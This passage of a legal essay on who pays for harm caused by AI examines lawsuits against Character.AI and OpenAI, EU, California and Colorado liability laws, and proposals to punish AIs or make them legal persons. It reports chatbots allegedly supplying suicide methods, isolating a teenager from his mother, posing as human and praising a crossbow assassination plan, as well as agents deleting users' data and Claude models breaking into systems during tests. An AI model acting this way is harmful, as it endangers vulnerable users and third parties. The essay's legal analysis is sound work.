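That distinction also affects whether a chatbot counts as a product. In Florida, strict product liability requires a defective "product", and courts generally don't count ideas or words as products, including those in *Dungeons & Dragons* books and violent video games. However, a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Judge Conway took the same approach and ruled that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app,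 but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its output. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects, but nearly any harmful answer is possible only because of how someone designed or trained the system. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a character's habit of claiming to be human is both a design choice and part of its output.

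Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected online services from most liability for content that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can generally sue the user but not the forum. Whether this protection covers a chatbot depends on who provided its words. A company could argue that they come from the user's prompts and from other people's writing in the training data. On Character.AI, users also wrote descriptions of custom characters, though Garcia alleged that the characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

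The argument that Section 230 shields chatbot companies looks weak, because the law counts anyone who is even partly responsible for creating content as its provider, and a chatbot composes sentences that no user posted. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content would fall outside the shield, though his remark wasn't a ruling. Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the claim concerned a dangerous design and not someone else's post.

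Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case never mentions Section 230, so that case isn't an example.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to rely on it as a confidant, and that it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody stepped in. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately loosened ChatGPT's rules for conversations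 about suicide, changing their accusation from recklessness to intentional misconduct.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that if anything could be called a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and banned bypassing ChatGPT's safeguards or using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

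Misuse is an old defence in product liability. Generally, a manufacturer isn't responsible for harm from a use it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, such as trimming a hedge with a lawnmower, but it has to plan for misuse it can foresee. In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, the user's fault can only reduce the damages.

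OpenAI's terms support the argument that Adam broke the rules, but the company also built software to detect the conversations about self-harm that it bans, so it evidently expects some users to have them. The more than 100 messages urging him to seek help are a stronger defence because they are evidence of care, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and kept responding.

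The law on liability for deaths linked to chatbots is still unsettled. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from November 2026, describes families in San Francisco who are still learning whether they can hold the company responsible. By 1 December, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI had been coordinated there, meaning one judge handles them together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

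### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. One victim's widow claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting, has also sued in federal court (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Her suit names more than a dozen companies affiliated with OpenAI (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

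OpenAI has said that ChatGPT gave the FSU gunman factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage the crime. In court, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

American law usually doesn't require people to warn others about a stranger's crime, but courts make exceptions for some relationships. Since a 1976 California ruling, for instance, therapists in many states have had to protect a person a patient seriously threatens. The plaintiffs can try to argue for a similar exception or use the foreseeable-risk rule that helped Garcia. OpenAI has also raised free speech as a defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the widow's reply that the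 company can't use the First Amendment to hide its conduct.

In early December 2026 these suits were still at roughly the stage Garcia's had reached in May 2025, with the two sides disputing whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Judge Conway's order may persuade other Florida judges but doesn't bind them.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a law that would fine companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes and make them pay victims (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October over a range of alleged violations (Bernard and Hendrix,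 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

OpenAI may find it harder to argue that it could not have known of the danger in lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where eight victims died. The company has acknowledged that it closed the shooter's account months earlier over violent content and decided not to alert the police. A US judge has ordered it to release the shooter's chats with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

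### How the arguments compare with the experiments

Any comparison with the experiments is an interpretation. No jury is known to have divided the fault in these three disputes, and most of the experiments involved other kinds of harm.

Much of the disagreement about foresight is over what the company had to foresee. OpenAI says it couldn't predict one man's attack, while Garcia needed to allege only that the app put young people in general at risk. The chatbot's maker might well have foreseen that some lonely teenager would come to harm without foreseeing which one or when. The last exchange in Garcia's evidence shows the difference, because the character's request to "come home" doesn't mention death, and someone would need to know the earlier conversations to see a danger in it. However, companies may store those conversations. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that a chatbot's memory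 captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Not knowing about a danger might help a company only a little. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the careless developer about equally whether or not it knew of the danger. So a jury that thinks OpenAI should have looked for the warning signs may treat it much like a company that saw them.

The experiments suggest that most people would blame the gunman more than anyone else. That would not necessarily help OpenAI, because the careless developer in Carro and Lagnado's study got heavy blame even when the user had ordered the robbery. A jury that divides fault into shares could assign the company a much smaller one, though Florida law may prevent that. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a shooting in a Walmart car park, the state's Supreme Court refused to let a careless property owner reduce its share by blaming the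 gunman. Whether courts will extend that rule to chatbots is uncertain.

Uthmeier has said that his prosecutors would bring murder charges against a person who had given the gunman the same answers. Carro and Lagnado's participants also judged a human who helped with a crime much more harshly than an AI that did the same. Prosecutors can't charge the chatbot, so they have to look for fault in the company. That fault is likely to be carelessness rather than a wish to see anyone die.

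In the suicide cases, the company can mainly shift blame to the teenager who died or to the parents. According to the Path Model of Blame, people assign less blame to someone who couldn't fully understand their own actions, so jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a 14-year-old. Blame for parents would depend more on whether they could have prevented the death. Sewell's parents took him to a therapist and confiscated his phone, but they didn't know what he was doing on the app. If a company blames them for not monitoring him, jurors may also ask why it didn't check his age.

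Joo's experiments suggest that a human-sounding AI can draw some blame away from the company. In court, the same feature could increase the company's share of the blame, because Garcia's main complaint was that the company had made its characters seem human. Jurors asked to judge the app's design may treat a chatbot's personality as evidence against the designer, even if people asked to judge the chatbot itself may see it as a reason to blame the chatbot.

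In the experiment closest to these cases, by Qiao and colleagues, a patient self-harms after talking to an AI assistant or a human helpline worker. Participants didn't rate the patient, and the story included no parents. Joo's study, which used a story about violent videos shown to a 3-year-old, didn't ask participants to rate the parents either. A study closer to Raine's case would ask people to divide the fault among the teenager, the parents, the company and the chatbot, and would tell only some participants that the company's software had flagged the messages.

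## Laws that decide who pays

Judge Conway had to fit a chatbot into product and negligence law that courts had developed for other things. Some legislatures have written liability rules with AI in mind. A European Union (EU) directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software. A California statute bars defendants from making one argument. A Colorado statute sets out how courts should split fault for discriminatory automated decisions.

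### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries must write it into national law.

Liability under the directive is strict, but victims still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or on a remote server, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Information isn't a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. This leaves some doubt about whether they cover a chatbot's harmful answer, which can be seen as either a software defect or bad information.

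Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, including some misuse. The preamble's examples are misuse by children and by a machine operator whose concentration lapses. According to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive would make both Tesla's argument about a reckless driver and OpenAI's argument about its terms of use harder to make.

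The preamble also covers cases like Matthias's elevators. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and this defence may reopen the gap. A developer could use it for behaviour its model learned in training. A victim could reply that everyone knows such models misbehave, even if nobody predicted this particular mistake. EU countries can abolish the defence for specific types of product.

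Proving a defect in an AI system is hard for someone who has seen only the result. Suppose the storage company's agent deletes a family's only photographs. The court would presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove:

- If the family has a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose evidence such as the agent's logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
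- The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If the case is still too complex to prove after disclosure, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. It doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

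The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

The storage company counts as a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own name. The developer is also liable if its model was the defective component, and the family can claim the whole loss from either company. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the companies owe, so if a neighbour who shared the account typed the vague instruction, jurors' blame for the neighbour wouldn't reduce the family's compensation. Blame leakage could still reduce it if jurors blamed the family, because the companies can pay less when the family itself was at fault.

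The directive's main weakness is that it covers few harms. It compensates only people, not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes data that someone uses for work, even if they also use it privately, so the bakery would get nothing for its tax records. It also excludes discrimination and purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for lost money. Of the four stories Nguyen and colleagues gave their mock jurors, probably only the weight-loss plan would qualify.

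### The defence that California banned

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. This applies to the developer, the storage company and the bookkeeper.

According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), no defendant had ever won by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The committee gives Air Canada as an example of a defendant that tried. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as barring any evidence about what an AI had done. Amendments in September 2025 made clear that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

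Those exceptions leave most of a defence intact. In the bakery case, the storage company couldn't tell a jury that its agent had acted on its own. But its lawyer could use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen how the agent would interpret "old", and a jury that agreed could reject a negligence claim altogether. The lawyer could also blame the bookkeeper for the message and the bakery for keeping no copies. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) reports that the bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail", but the remaining defences may limit its power.

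The ban may matter most for what jurors hear. More than a third of Nguyen's participants gave an AI some of the fault when the form allowed it, so some jurors would be open to a lawyer's argument that the AI was to blame. But the statute doesn't specify who should take on the AI's share of the fault. The state's Senate Appropriations Committee expected that the ban might improve plaintiffs' chances and encourage more lawsuits.

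### Relative fault in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 AI act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential public services.

Suppose an employer rejects a woman because a vendor's screening tool marks down women, as Amazon's abandoned program did. The vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. She sues both under the state's existing discrimination law and wins $100,000. The court has to assign each a share of the liability based on their "relative fault for the violation". If it puts 70% on the employer and 30% on the vendor, they owe $70,000 and $30,000. The act doesn't create joint and several liability, which would let her collect the full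 amount from either one, but it leaves in place whatever existing law allows. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, she may collect only the employer's $70,000.

The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor had intended, advertised or agreed to. A vendor that sold the tool for scheduling interviews would owe nothing under these provisions if the employer used it to rank applicants. The act also voids contract clauses that make one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer to contracts, but Colorado's legislators evidently didn't want to.

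Using an automated tool is no excuse under the act, but the applicant still has to prove discrimination. If her claim depends on intent, she may face jurors like Bigman's participants, who were less willing to find a company liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm did the screening.

The employer also has to tell her within 30 days what role the tool played and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who doesn't simply default to the tool's output. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's office as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wants a binding delay instead, because a promise of leniency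 doesn't bind anyone later.

### The same harms under each law

| Harm | EU directive | California's AB 316 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screening tool rejects a woman because of her sex | Not covered | Employer and vendor can't blame the tool's autonomy; other state law decides who pays | Employer and vendor each answer for their relative fault |
| An agent deletes a bakery's tax records | Not covered, because the data are professional | Storage company, developer and bookkeeper can't blame the agent's autonomy; other state law decides who pays | Not covered |
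| An agent deletes a family's only photographs | Storage company liable without proof of fault if the agent was defective; developer too if its model was the defective part | Same as for the bakery | Not covered |

Neither the EU directive nor Colorado's act covers the bakery's loss, and AB 316 gives the bakery no claim of its own. Even the family might not recover much, because the photographs may have little market value and compensation for distress depends on national law.

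In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case in lawsuits over someone's fault, including for discrimination. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split over reviving it in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said the EU's AI Act was enough.

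The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm that an AI causes before it goes on sale. The break-ins by Claude models, for example, happened during tests, and the victims were organisations, which the product directive doesn't compensate. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

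In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. The draft has one Republican backer. A rule like that might help the bakery, depending on what counts as unintended when a user has typed "clear out the old stuff".

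### The wish to punish a machine

All of these rules make people or companies pay. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, ran two studies with 3,559 participants in total and found that people also want to punish the machine. The participants wanted this even though they didn't think automated agents had mental states. They also didn't believe that punishment would deter the agents or give them what they deserved. And they were unwilling to grant agents the things that would make legal punishment possible, such as assets of their own. (A fine means nothing to a defendant that can't own money.)

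This is more direct evidence for Danaher's retribution gap than the drone experiment, because Kneer and Christen never asked about punishment. But it isn't clear what people want when they say a robot should be punished while doubting that punishment would achieve anything. They may mostly want to register that something wrong happened, and a public finding about the harm or a penalty for the company might satisfy them just as well. If not, Danaher's worry about scapegoats becomes more serious.

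Nguyen and colleagues cite another study by Lima's team, in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines cause, and expected developers to pay more. They also cite research by Hans on jurors in cases against companies, which found no support for the simple idea that jurors make companies pay because they are rich. The jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but they were also suspicious of the injured people who sued.

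### Whether the law should follow public blame

Under Colorado's act and in American jury trials, payment depends on judgments of relative fault. The EU directive mostly does not rely on such judgments, and its preamble describes liability without fault as the "sole means" of fairly apportioning the risks of modern technology.

One argument for laws that follow public blame is that courts may lose the public's trust if they regularly let off the party that most people think is at fault, as Danaher fears. Another is that a rule jurors find unfair may not have its intended effect, since Best and Donohue's figures suggest that juries apply their own sense of fault whatever the rule is.

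But public blame is unstable. It can shift when jurors learn how often an AI raises false alarms, which is relevant evidence, but perhaps also when a story gives the AI a name and a hobby. Lawyers choose how to describe the AI, and a company will often have better lawyers than the person it harmed.

Many economists would also object that the purpose of liability is to prevent harm, so it should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whether or not they are to blame. Suppose the storage company's agent wrongly deletes files in one job out of 10,000, with an average loss of $20,000, so the expected loss is $2 per job. Keeping deleted files for a month would cost the company 80 cents per job and prevent nine in ten of these losses, saving an expected $1.80 per job.

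If the company has to pay for every loss, it will keep the files, because spending 80 cents saves it $1.80. If juries put 30% of each loss on the company and the rest on users, keeping the files saves it only 54 cents. Leaving its reputation aside, the company then has no financial reason to keep them, and the losses continue. A confirmation prompt that cost 10 cents and worked equally well would be worth adding in both cases. Dividing losses by blame therefore does the most damage when the best precaution is expensive, since even a badly skewed jury gives the company enough reason to take a cheap one. Making the company pay for everything also has a drawback, because users then have less reason to write careful instructions.

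The party that jurors blame most may be bankrupt and unable to pay the victim. The EU directive allows countries to set up compensation funds for victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money.

The objections to using blame to decide compensation are stronger than the objections to using it to decide punishment. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) describes the view that punishment may serve purposes such as deterrence but must never exceed what the offender is to blame for. Compensation has no such limit, and can come from a company that did nothing wrong. The law could therefore make companies pay victims under strict liability and still base punishment on fault. The public might accept that, since Lima's participants expected developers to pay more than users. The evidence is mixed, though, because participants in the bail experiments answered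 questions about blame and compensation in much the same way.

### Making the AI a legal person

Some people have instead proposed making the AI itself a legal person that others can sue. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing, so the idea isn't absurd. If the AI had its own assets or insurance, victims would have a single defendant and wouldn't need to work out which of several firms had caused the harm.

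Another argument for giving robots legal status is based on their welfare. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?* follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in treating the ability to suffer as the usual test for moral and legal standing. That test is about protecting robots, and an AI that can't suffer could still be a convenient defendant. The ability to suffer matters more for punishment, if Sparrow is right that punishment has to make its target suffer.

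Critics worry that companies could use the new legal person to avoid liability. The California Senate's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that could let those who profit from AI avoid liability for its harms. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot shows how a company might try this. Personhood seems to add little for victims, because requiring the company to insure its AI would provide the same money and leave the company as the defendant if the insurance ran out.

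Criminal law is less clear. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. He had told his chatbot companion about the plan, and it called the plan "very wise". The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable, and didn't focus on the company that made it.

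Krook also considers agents that hire people online to do physical jobs. Someone might deliver a package without knowing that the delivery was part of a crime, and the user might have asked only for something legal. The law can't convict the agent, which is not a legal person and has no guilty mind in the legal sense. Nerantzi and Sartor argue instead that some advanced agents can plausibly have criminal intent, but they still think such cases are hard because punishment requires culpability.

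Krook thinks holding the agent itself responsible is impractical. He would make users, and the people agents hire, strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and punish those who knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Strict criminal liability is harder to justify than strict liability for damages, because it punishes people who may not be to blame. A courier who should have been suspicious of a package is a more sympathetic defendant than a company with a faulty product, and could easily become another moral crumple zone.
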